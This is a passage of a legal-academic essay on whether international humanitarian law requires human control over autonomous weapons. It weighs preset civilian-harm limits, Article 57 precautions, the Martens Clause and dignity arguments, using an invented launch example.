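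How much doubt is acceptable also depends on the place. A reasonable attacker accepts more doubt in battle than in a quiet district, so a weapon with a fixed threshold chosen for battle may be unlawful to use in the district. Schmitt says in the reply that when the weapon cannot identify a person or object well enough, it must treat them as civilian and include any expected harm to them in the proportionality calculation for a nearby target.

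### A launch decision with illustrative numbers

In this example, a commander wants to destroy radar vehicles before an air raid. It is one o'clock, and her aircraft will cross the area at three. She has a munition with several guided charges. The numbers that follow are invented.

Her first problem is that she cannot be sure what the weapon will attack. She thinks there are four radar vehicles in the search area, along with some civilian trucks that look like them. Judging by tests, the weapon at its normal setting recognises 90 per cent of radar vehicles and misidentifies 1 per cent of similar trucks as radar vehicles. A stricter setting misidentifies fewer trucks but misses more radar vehicles.

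| | Farmland, normal setting | Town, normal setting | Town, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicles | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Similar civilian trucks | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Radar vehicles recognised | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Trucks mistaken for radars | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected strikes on radars | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Expected strikes on trucks | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of strikes that hit a truck | about 5% | about 36% | about 8% |

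At the same setting, the weapon hits a truck in about one strike in nineteen over the farmland and in more than one in three over the town. No programmer could have known which place the commander would choose. Launching over the town at the normal setting would be very hard to justify. The stricter setting reduces these mistakes but leaves more radars that can threaten her aircraft.

She chooses the farmland. The limit on civilian harm is one expected death for each radar vehicle, so 3.6 expected strikes on radars could cause up to 3.6 expected deaths. She must add the people in trucks struck by mistake, because the weapon's software classifies those trucks as radar vehicles and leaves the people out of its estimate. If each truck carries two people and a strike kills both, 0.2 expected mistaken strikes add 0.4 expected deaths. Before launching, she must therefore judge whether up to four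 expected civilian deaths would be excessive for a safe route through the air defences. She also sets the weapon to stop at three o'clock, when the radars become much less important.

The weapon finds its first radar vehicle in an empty field, estimates 0.1 deaths and strikes. The second is beside a farmhouse. Her staff have assumed that four people live there, each with an even chance of dying in the blast, so the estimate is two and the weapon holds fire. The third is beside a village school. Displaced families moved into the school the night before, but the staff's map lists it as empty on a Saturday, so the weapon estimates zero deaths and strikes.

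The weapon did what its settings required. Whether the commander broke the law depends on what she expected and whether that expectation was reasonable. If reports of displaced families had reached her headquarters by noon, she should have changed the map or the search area. If a report arrived during the flight and she had a link to the weapon, she could have changed its settings. Schmitt and Thurnher give intelligence about displaced civilians as a reason to adjust a weapon remotely.

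### When the commander must use another weapon

An attacker must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons, and Schmitt and Thurnher call this rule "the key to the controversy". If a weapon under human control would cause less civilian harm, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk, the attacker may not use the autonomous weapon, even if its settings are sensible and the harm would be proportionate.

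In the radar example, suppose a piloted drone would cause one expected civilian death instead of four, because its pilot would look at each vehicle before firing. If the drone can do the job by three o'clock, the commander must use it. She can refuse if the air defences would probably shoot it down or if jamming would cut its link. Those are also the conditions in which armies most want autonomous weapons, so the rule may seldom stop a commander from using one in the cases people worry about most. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity".

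Other precautions apply before the launch and during the flight. The attacker must make full use of any sensors that would improve identification, including those on other aircraft. If it is feasible to use a surveillance drone first to narrow down where the enemy is, the commander may not send the autonomous weapon alone. When two targets offer a similar advantage, she must also attack the one that puts civilians in less danger, for example when choosing between electrical substations and transmission lines.

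The rule on choosing weapons can also favour autonomy. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that if an autonomous weapon had better sensors than the crewed alternatives, a ban would leave commanders free to use the more harmful weapon. Schmitt went further in Just Security's *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them* (2015), arguing that the law requires a commander to use an autonomous weapon if one is available and would avoid or reduce harm to civilians. This follows from the rule if the weapon would do less harm to civilians in the place where it is to be used. An army's general claim that its machines are more accurate than its soldiers would not be enough.

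### Whether a preset number can replace a judgement

A limit on civilian harm set in advance can be lawful even for tanks that nobody has seen. The commander only needs to know the value of the least important tank the weapon is likely to attack. Suppose that destroying a tank that is firing on her troops would justify five civilian deaths, and that destroying one held in reserve would justify one. A limit of one death is then acceptable for both. It will rule out some lawful attacks on the first tank, but it will prevent disproportionate attacks on either, provided the weapon's estimates of harm are right. This is probably the best reason for Schmitt and Thurnher's demand that a fixed limit be very conservative, though they do not put it this way.

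However, some tanks have almost no military value, such as one that has run out of fuel behind a front that has already moved on. If such a tank could be in the search area and the weapon cannot recognise its condition, the only safe limit on civilian deaths is zero. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the commander should leave the weapon behind when a tank does not justify any civilian deaths. That covers a whole phase of a war in which tanks have little value, but not a single nearly worthless tank among ten valuable ones.

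Schmitt came close to this conclusion in the Just Security article. He wrote that autonomous weapons become less reliable on proportionality as time and distance from launch increase, unless their programming permits attacks only at "no or low levels of collateral damage". A weapon limited to such attacks avoids most of the problem of valuing the target. It could still be useful against warships or in empty country, but much less so in a town.

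The method does not itself keep the limit on civilian deaths low. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, their army used the same method with a far higher fixed limit. Schmitt and Thurnher would rightly say that an unreasonable limit makes the attack unlawful. But once an army has set a limit, its officers may treat any estimate below it as permission to strike. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026) predicts that AI will make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. An officer whose screen shows an expected 0.8 deaths against a limit of one may find it hard to say that the strike would still be excessive.

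Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, would probably reject even a conservative preset limit when the target is a person. They regard modern warfare as an exercise of executive power against individuals, which carries the administrative law duty to exercise proper discretion. An official who applies a fixed rule without considering the individual case may breach that duty, and a preset limit looks like such a rule. This objection would apply even if the limit produced good results.

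### Whether the weapon only applies criteria

A conservative limit on civilian harm does not protect a truck driver if the software has mistaken his truck for a radar vehicle. Such a mistake is a problem for the fourth premise, that the weapon merely applies human criteria. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and establishing which particular object is the target. Sari argues that nobody can complete this duty when they switch the weapon on, because it concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will strike, and at that point they have only a description.

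The order of the duties makes this problem worse for advance judgement. Proportionality applies to attacks on lawful targets, so verification has to come first. Sari reasons that a commander who cannot finish verifying at launch cannot properly assess proportionality then either. According to Sari, the ICRC suggested in 2026 that the operator must complete verification before launching. If Sari is right, it is hard to see how an operator could do this with a weapon that searches for its own targets.

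Schmitt and Thurnher have a partial answer. They require full use of the weapon's own sensors, so they accept that some verification happens after launch. They can say that this verification is fact-finding, like a soldier measuring the distance to a hospital, and that a human decided in advance what the facts would mean in law. That works well for a radar vehicle of a known military type, because almost any vehicle that truly fits the description is a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 defence of autonomous weapons, similarly describes distinction in attacks on military equipment as largely a matter of recognising objects. The answer is much weaker for people, because whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a guard or a farmer protecting his animals is partly a legal question, and no description written in advance is likely to cover every case.

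### What the programmer and the commander can know

A programmer who gives a weapon a fixed limit during development does not know which war it will be used in, or where. Schmitt and Thurnher make a similar point elsewhere in their article, about the legal review of new weapons. They write that it is generally inappropriate to judge compliance with proportionality in advance, because proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack. The programmer knows no more about those circumstances than the reviewing lawyer does.

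The two passages are consistent only if the programmer's number is not the proportionality judgement. That seems to be what Schmitt and Thurnher mean when they compare the thresholds to rules of engagement. On that reading, the commander makes the judgement when she decides that the number is suitable for the time and place of the attack. The argument can therefore hold even if the programmer doesn't know those circumstances, but it depends heavily on the commander being well informed.

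The commander does not need perfect information. *Bombs, Bots* relies on the Rendulic rule, under which a commander is judged on the information reasonably available to her when she decided. The rule comes from a war crimes trial of German generals after the Second World War. A pilot who cannot see that a man in a trench is badly wounded is not judged by what a soldier standing over him would know. *Bombs, Bots* also argues that a reliable weapon makes predictable mistakes. A commander who knows that an anti-tank weapon sometimes attacks heavy construction vehicles can find out whether anyone is building in the area.

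If a commander is judged on what she knew at launch, she can be blamed for less when she knows little about the streets below. This could reward ignorance, but the duty to take feasible precautions partly prevents that. If she could have sent a surveillance drone first and chose not to, her lack of information does not excuse her.

She also has to understand the settings. A confidence score of 95 per cent is harder to understand than a limit of one civilian, because the software's errors in a test area may be a poor guide to its errors in a town with different vehicles, weather and light. Some weapons may also go on learning after launch. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that such a weapon may change its behaviour without human input, which raises problems under the rules on doubt and verification. If the criteria can change during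 the flight, the commander has not really approved the ones the weapon applies.

Schmitt shared this worry in 2015. He had asked an expert whether a weapon might one day "learn" that killing everyone was more efficient than attacking only targets that met its preset criteria. The expert ruled this out for the near future, but not altogether. Schmitt wrote that the reply gave him "great pause".

### Schmitt's later view of control

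By 2015 Schmitt also described advance limits as a form of control. In the Just Security article he wrote that a weapon would arguably be within meaningful human control if its programming narrowly limited what it could engage. Easy recall, or careful limits on how and how much the weapon learned, might also be enough. In 2013 he had conceded that a human might lack control over a particular engagement, but argued that someone was still responsible. The two positions are compatible because a person can control how a weapon is used without controlling each strike. But the later one is a partial concession to states that want the law to require human control, whereas in 2013 he had mostly argued that they did not need it.

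Schmitt also became more open to new rules. He still thought a complete ban premature but did not rule out supporting one later. He suggested that states could prohibit autonomous weapons in cities and other places where they are especially dangerous to civilians. In 2013 he and Thurnher had called the existing restrictions on the use of weapons "sufficiently robust" to protect humanitarian values. Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* cited their article to support a similar view, that the law already provided a strong set of basic requirements. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, asks whether humanitarian law itself has to change to govern these weapons.

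Schmitt may soon give a fuller answer in the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a guide for commanders and their legal advisers. He and Sean Watts lead the Lieber Institute's work on the manual. Drafting began in January 2025, and the institute expects the project to continue into 2027.

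## The argument that a human must decide on each attack

Two months after Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch, Richard Moyes's campaign group, Article 36, took the opposite view of advance control. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) accepts that a human will always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, but adds that this "alone is clearly not sufficient human control". The group wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack.

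### Control over individual attacks

Article 36 was responding to British policy, which seemed inconsistent. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who can then authorise an attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire without authorisation, and believed this would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles. The ministry's position went further than that of Schmitt, who wanted humans to make those assessments before the launch.

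The group proposed three minimum requirements for control over an attack. The people who plan and carry it out must have adequate information about the area, the reason for selecting each target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

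The commander who launched the radar-hunting munition would fail the information test because she knows something about the search area but nothing about the particular vehicle the weapon will select. She acts only once, so she would pass the test of positive action only if the whole flight counts as one attack. That test would also exclude a supervised weapon that fires unless its operator objects, at least if each shot counts as a separate attack.

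Article 36's detailed position is less strict than its slogan. The group accepts that one attack may include several targets, but thinks control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks "that require specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". This seems to allow multiple attacks that do not need such consideration, such as attacks on tanks crossing an empty valley. The group also acknowledges that armed forces already use anti-missile guns on ships and munitions that sense their own targets. People defend these as lawful because the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long they work. The group worries that, without a definition of meaningful control, armed forces will gradually accept less of it.

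Article 36 kept to this position. Article 36 (2015) rejected merely pressing a button as sufficient human control, as Roff and Moyes did a year later. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) still called for control over "every individual attack".

The proposal rests on Article 36's view that the law of war gets its authority from people who could break it and repeatedly choose not to. A machine makes no such choice, and nobody would want to field one that could. When the Ministry of Defence wrote that proportionality and distinction would be difficult for a machine to "solve", Article 36 objected that these rules require a moral judgement from the commander, who is free to make it badly or to ignore the rule. The view fairly describes how customary law develops, but it does not quite answer Schmitt's argument, because a commander who sets a strict limit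 on civilian deaths before a launch has also chosen to comply.

Article 36 thought there was a strong argument that fully autonomous weapons are incompatible with the nature of humanitarian law, but it did not claim that its rule was already law. It conceded that existing rules do not explicitly prohibit these weapons or explicitly require meaningful human control of every attack. Others believe that the rules on precautions already require such control.

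### The argument from Article 57

Article 57(2)(a) of the Protocol lists what "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do beforehand. That phrase seems to mean people, and the duties apply to each attack. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on facts that nobody knows until shortly before the strike, such as who is in the street. If all of this is right, a person has to judge each attack shortly before it happens.

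The ICRC's position is close to this. It told states in 2018 that the law requires those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks to make certain judgements when launching them. In 2019 it added that these judgements must be context-specific, and that any AI used in an attack must enable combatants to make them. Jensen (2020) quotes both statements in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* and disagrees. He examines each duty in Article 57 and finds no existing requirement for human judgement in selecting and attacking targets.

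Jensen has two replies to the premise that the duties bind people. One is that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which machines may one day carry out as well as people do, or better. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" instead of the best that is humanly possible. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that enhancing human control is not an aim of the treaties in itself, and that control is only a means of achieving distinction, proportionality and precautions. He also cites the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law centres on humans only because of its history and that lawyers could adapt the standard of the "reasonable military commander" to machines.

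This reply fits the wording badly. Article 57(1) requires that "constant care shall be taken" to spare civilians without saying by whom, but Article 57(2)(a) specifies who must take precautions, and nobody can hold a munition to a legal duty. Kurosaki's suggestion is about what the law could become. Still, people who have a duty need not do all the work themselves. A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, but she can do that through a scout, a radar operator or, if it is good enough, software. So the premise is true, but it establishes only that people must ensure the attack complies with the law.

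Jensen's other reply is that "those who plan or decide" covers many more people than the one who fires. When diplomats negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase was ambiguous and might burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, and announced that Switzerland would read it as covering only the high command. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden raised similar concerns. According to the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a very large majority nevertheless wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. Jensen concludes that the phrase includes the commanders who order autonomous weapons into battle.

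That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the person nearest the target must decide. But the delegates were arguing about which people should decide, and the drafting history does not show that they considered a target nobody had identified.

An example that Jensen takes from the researcher Merel Ekelhof has the same limitation. An F-16 pilot flies to bomb an enemy position in weather so poor that he cannot see it. He relies on his briefing, the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the bomb, and the bomb's guidance system. He gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. This ordinary practice shows that armies spread control across many people. It is lawful because a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed that target. The pilot's ignorance matters little because other people have the knowledge he lacks, whereas nobody has that knowledge in the case of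 the radar hunter.

The premise that the duties apply to each attack is the least disputed of the three, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. One person may decide on several attacks in advance if she knows enough about each, as with the five vehicles in two towns.

Most of the argument therefore depends on when proportionality must be judged, and the text supports advance control. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, which ties the judgement to the harm expected when they decide to launch. Facts that emerge later come under a separate duty to cancel or suspend the attack.

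Supporters of a human decision at the time of each attack can point to the duty of constant care. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to cyber operations that Schmitt edited, interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. Jensen was one of the manual's experts, who agreed on this unanimously. He applies the duty to autonomous systems too, but thinks armed forces can meet it by making sure the system itself can take constant care.

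Jensen attaches a large condition to his conclusion, writing that states may neither develop nor use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the required precautions. He accepts that it is unclear what the technology will allow. If the weapon cannot judge whether harm would be excessive, a person must have judged this beforehand, with enough knowledge to do so. Article 57 does not generally require a human to decide on each attack just before it happens, but in a crowded town a commander may be unable to comply with it unless someone checks again before the attack.

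### Whether the Martens Clause fills a gap

Critics of autonomous weapons also appeal to the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The clause now appears in Article 1(2) of the Protocol. In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps people under the protection of custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch relied on it in 2012. Critics argue that if most people are appalled by the idea of machines choosing whom to kill, the clause already prohibits it.

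Schmitt argued that the clause applies only where treaty law has no rule, and is not an additional test for every new weapon. He thought it now covered little, since treaties already contain detailed rules on weapons and attacks.

The rules on attacks cover every weapon, so they apply when an autonomous weapon kills civilians. But no treaty rule settles whether a human has to make the final decision to attack. A critic can call that a gap in the law, but a military lawyer can treat it as permission, with some support from the International Court of Justice. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court found that no rule makes the legality of using a weapon depend on specific authorisation.

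In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) support a human control requirement but are wary of deriving it from the principle of humanity. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers do, and they find no explicit rule requiring human control. They think lawyers could treat the lack of a rule as a gap and fill it with the principle of humanity, but they see two legal risks in doing so.

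The first is that states may ignore the result. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, and used the general principles of humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets. No treaty contained such a duty, and important states and commentators largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky expect similar resistance here, especially while people disagree about whether autonomous weapons would reduce suffering.

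Shany and Shereshevsky consider the other risk more serious. If lawyers may derive new prohibitions from the principle of humanity, their opponents can derive new permissions from military necessity, which is also a general principle. They mention attacks on a militant group's financial assets and refusals to let in relief supplies as examples. This seems a good reason for caution, because armies and their governments have far more influence over how the law develops than campaigners do. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a specific new rule on autonomous weapons.

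Another difficulty is that the principle of humanity in the Martens Clause may favour autonomous weapons. Jensen reports Kurosaki's argument that the clause supports them if they spare civilians. However a lawyer reads the clause, she needs a moral argument about what is wrong with the weapon.

### Whether only a moral agent may decide to kill

The usual moral argument is that only a being that understands what it means to die should decide to kill someone. A weapon cannot understand this, and the person it kills is treated as an object that matched a description. People often put this in terms of human dignity. Peter Asaro makes the related claim that justice depends on human reason and cannot be left to an automated process. Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect.

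Philosophers have not settled any of this. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, disputes that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that people already accept. Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, thinks that those who want a ban on these grounds face several major obstacles, starting with the concept of dignity. People already accept the use of artillery, even though death from a shell does not seem dignified.

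Shany and Shereshevsky also point out that if programmers and commanders have set a weapon to carry out only lawful attacks, it is not obvious how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier who pulls a trigger. The difference, they argue, is that the soldier can still choose not to fire.

Shany and Shereshevsky use a story George Orwell told about the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who jumped out of a trench and ran along the top, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The law allowed Orwell to fire, but he did not, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature and not a fascist. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom helps keep war human. It matters to the soldier, who remains more than a cog, and to the enemy, who can hope that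 somebody will decide not to shoot. An autonomous weapon without human control would attack everyone who met its criteria, and might use force to the full extent the law allows.

A commander could reply that she can make the weapon's criteria stricter than the law requires, as rules of engagement can be, for instance by excluding soldiers who are running away. But she can include only the kinds of mercy she has thought of, and probably no one would have thought of the trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

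They also concede that if autonomous weapons reduced suffering by enough, that could outweigh the loss of choice. So they are not arguing for an absolute prohibition, and a state could answer them with good enough evidence that the weapons save lives.

### A basis in human rights law

Shany and Shereshevsky look to human rights law because it deals with dignity more directly than the law of war does. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had argued that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life, and that it requires deliberate human decisions about the use of weapons. He wrote that a person facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

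The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, adopted part of this view in a general comment published in 2019. Both Heyns and Shany were members at the time. The committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It said states should not develop and use them, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right. The committee did not require human control and, as Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge, it identified the questions without answering them.

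A second obstacle is that when the two bodies of law conflict, lawyers usually apply the one made for the situation, a principle called *lex specialis*. On the battlefield, that is normally humanitarian law. The International Court of Justice applied this principle to killing in its 1996 opinion, when it held that humanitarian law determines which killings in war are arbitrary and so violate the right to life.

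Shany and Shereshevsky argue that there is no conflict. In their view, humanitarian law neither supports nor opposes a human control requirement, so human rights law can supply one, much as it supplies rules on privacy and data protection during wars. The comparison is ingenious but not very close. Humanitarian law contains little about personal data, whereas its main subject is who may be killed, and how. A government could reasonably answer that humanitarian law already covers the subject.

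They acknowledge that human rights law has almost never been applied to targeting decisions in the conduct of hostilities, and that it is uncertain whether states would accept it there. States also dispute how far their human rights obligations extend to people affected by their military operations. A human rights argument is probably more useful for police weapons, or for strikes far from any battlefield, than for a munition used against radar vehicles on the front line.

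### Flawed soldiers and flawed machines

The strongest objection to the moral argument is that it favors human killers even when they kill more civilians than machines would. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, makes this objection at length in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never panics. Decades of psychological research show that real people in danger are biased, frightened and tired. Heller thought it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons complied with humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

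Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence came from companies selling the technology. One figure, close to 95 per cent accuracy at spotting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. They also report that users of the American Maven targeting system could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

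Schwarz and Renic also disagree with Heller about the decision to kill. Heller argued that a weapon does not really decide anything, because humans determine what kinds of people and objects it will attack. He compared it with the CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding. Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a system whose exact actions nobody can predict is "really the same" as deciding to kill in the moment. A mine that listens for submarines has a much narrower task than software that selects people using a broad set of criteria. A soldier who shoots at a possible hiding place may not know who is there, but he understands what it is to kill someone.

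In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapons. She points out that armies mostly combine people and software, so human and machine mistakes are hard to separate. There are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's, and no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. She also thinks that distinction and proportionality require judgements about context, and that recognising objects is not enough to make them.

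In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his 2025 reply to all three, Heller now says only that it is possible, but not certain, that machines will do better than soldiers in many situations. He thinks this may happen fairly soon in air and sea combat, but may take decades or never happen in close fighting in cities. Before using an autonomous weapon in a particular situation, he argues, a state must show that it would comply at least as well as soldiers would. If the machines never manage this, he will "happily" join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

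Heller concedes nothing on the law. He argues that humanitarian law has a "machine logic", because it sorts the world into pairs such as combatant and civilian, or fighting and surrendering, usually by what people can see. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. The rules work this way because soldiers are bad at reading minds. Heller adds that telling a tank from a pickup truck is the same task for a person and a machine, and that people often get it wrong.

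This argument is persuasive about tanks and uniforms. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, and mentions one from his earlier article involving two boys with toy guns. But his examples all concern distinction, where the task is to tell visibly different things apart. Proportionality requires weighing, and he does not explain how a machine would weigh a radar vehicle against the people in a farmhouse. Schmitt and Thurnher's answer, that a human sets the value beforehand, would fill this gap better than anything Heller offers.

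Heller suspects that his critics simply assume that wars fought by humans are more humane. Even if only humans can choose mercy, he thinks the unintended consequences of sparing lawful targets are more likely to make war less humane. For example, a soldier who is spared may kill somebody the next day. Humans can also feel hatred, not only compassion. He wants humans in the loop only if the weapon cannot be trusted to comply with the law.

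Heller is right that his critics need to account for the civilians whom a better machine would save. Shany and Shereshevsky do so by allowing a large enough benefit to override the value of human choice. Schwarz and Renic describe machines as permanently unfit to kill, and it is harder to tell what evidence would change their minds. But Heller's test cannot show that saving civilians is all that matters, because someone who thinks that killing by machine is wrong in itself already accepts that avoiding it may mean more civilian deaths.

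### A decision on each target, or a decision somewhere

Suppose that only a moral agent may decide to kill. A commander who sends a munition into a forest to find and kill enemy soldiers is a moral agent. She understands death and has decided that people will die, but not which people. The argument therefore requires a human decision on each target only if a decision to kill must be about a particular person. Ordinary warfare does not meet that standard, because gunners who shell a trench do not decide about each soldier in it.

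Schwarz and Renic would answer that the gunners understand what they are doing and can take responsibility for it, but so can the commander. Their question about whether human judgement is present in "sufficient quantities" is a better reply, because the gunners' decision covers one trench for a few minutes, while the commander's may cover a whole forest for a day. That is a good reason to limit the area and the time, but such limits are forms of advance control.

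The argument from choice comes closest to requiring human involvement for every target, because mercy like Orwell's is possible only once the man is in view. But it requires only a chance to hold back, not a positive decision to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky accept a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, while Article 36 more strictly demands a positive action. The argument is also weak when the target contains no people, as with an incoming missile or an empty radar vehicle.

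Shany and Shereshevsky care about the formal ability to choose, so they think a soldier who defers to targeting software keeps his agency, because he could still refuse. They stress that there may be other serious objections to the software. Oddly, by that measure an officer who spends twenty seconds on a name from Lavender satisfies the argument, but the commander who watched the empty valley before launching does not if her weapon has no communications link, even though she has surely thought harder about whom she is going to kill.

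Requiring a person to approve every target can cause some of the harm that the moral argument is meant to prevent. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse. The work of an officer who approves 80 targets an hour is both officially authorised and routine.

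Article 36 called for a human decision on each attack, not each target, so it never required a separate moral decision about each person who might die. Its demand is easier to defend as a rule about knowledge and responsibility. Under that rule, a person must know enough about a place and the people likely to be in it before ordering an attack there, and must answer for the result. How often she has to decide again would then depend on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini would vary the required level of control in roughly this way. Anyone who wants to require a decision about each person has to explain why that rule would not also prohibit artillery.

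## Whether a human must be able to stop an attack after launch

After launching an attack, a commander may learn that her assessment was mistaken or that the facts have changed. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I then seems to require her to take constant care to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If her munition has no communications link, she cannot do either very well while it is in flight. These duties are probably the best textual argument for contemporaneous control, because a commander cannot finish performing them before launch.

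### Constant care and the duty to cancel

Article 57(1) requires constant care "in the conduct of military operations", a wider term than "attacks". Jensen cites the 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which counts any movement or manoeuvre that armed forces make "with a view to combat" as a military operation. The duty therefore applies while a munition is still searching for a target. It applies even to unarmed machines. Jensen quotes the scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who think an autonomous aircraft should be able to avoid civilian air traffic and should not crash into civilian property when it loses its communications link.

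The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), is more definite. It applies once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection (as hospitals do), or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

Both provisions are in the passive voice and don't specify who must act, whereas the duties to verify targets and choose weapons fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari reports that the ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol treated those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it, because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong and circumstances might have changed since. The drafters seem to have been thinking of someone like a pilot, who arrives later and can see more than the planners could.

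Under later practice, many people can hold this responsibility. In the British military manual, it falls on anyone with any discretion in how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Switzerland, which had wanted Article 57(2) to cover only the high command, withdrew its reservation in 2005. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* adds that people who neither planned nor decided on an attack must still take appropriate steps if they learn that the target is protected. For a loitering munition, the duty to cancel could therefore fall on the commander, an operator who monitors the flight, and an intelligence officer who hears that a school near the radar is full of people.

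### What is feasible once the weapon is in the air

Several treaties define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. The word "feasible" qualifies the duty to verify a target, but it does not appear in Article 57(2)(b), under which an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended". The ICRC's statement of the customary rule, however, requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel. The difference probably matters little, since the law can hardly require a gunner to stop a shell already fired.

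Feasibility depends on risk and competing needs as well as on technology. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an attacker need not send a surveillance aircraft to help identify targets if the risk to the aircraft outweighs the improvement in identification, or if the aircraft is more useful elsewhere. The same reasoning should apply after launch. A commander who has an idle drone and can fly it safely should keep watching the search area, at least if she can act on what she sees. She need not do so if the enemy would shoot the drone down within minutes.

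Attackers cannot escape the duty by choosing not to look. In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC says that they must gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. National manuals have similar requirements for ordinary targeting. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved. Under the Norwegian manual, attackers who lose sight of a person they intend to attack must identify that person again.

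### Whether someone has to be watching

The duty to cancel begins when something "becomes apparent". One reading is that it must become apparent to a person, so the law presupposes somebody who follows the attack and can intervene. The ICRC comes close to this reading. It argues that instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", and cites the duty to cancel as evidence. It also considers a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse insufficient by itself, and says that the design of autonomous weapons must allow users to monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also lists supervision among the measures of human control, but calls for intervention only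 "where necessary".

The ICRC then makes an exception for weapons that do not allow their users to intervene, provided they can destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. If Article 57(2)(b) always required a human able to stop the attack, these weapons would be unlawful even with those features. So the ICRC's position is better understood as a strong preference for supervision than as a claim that every unsupervised attack breaks the law.

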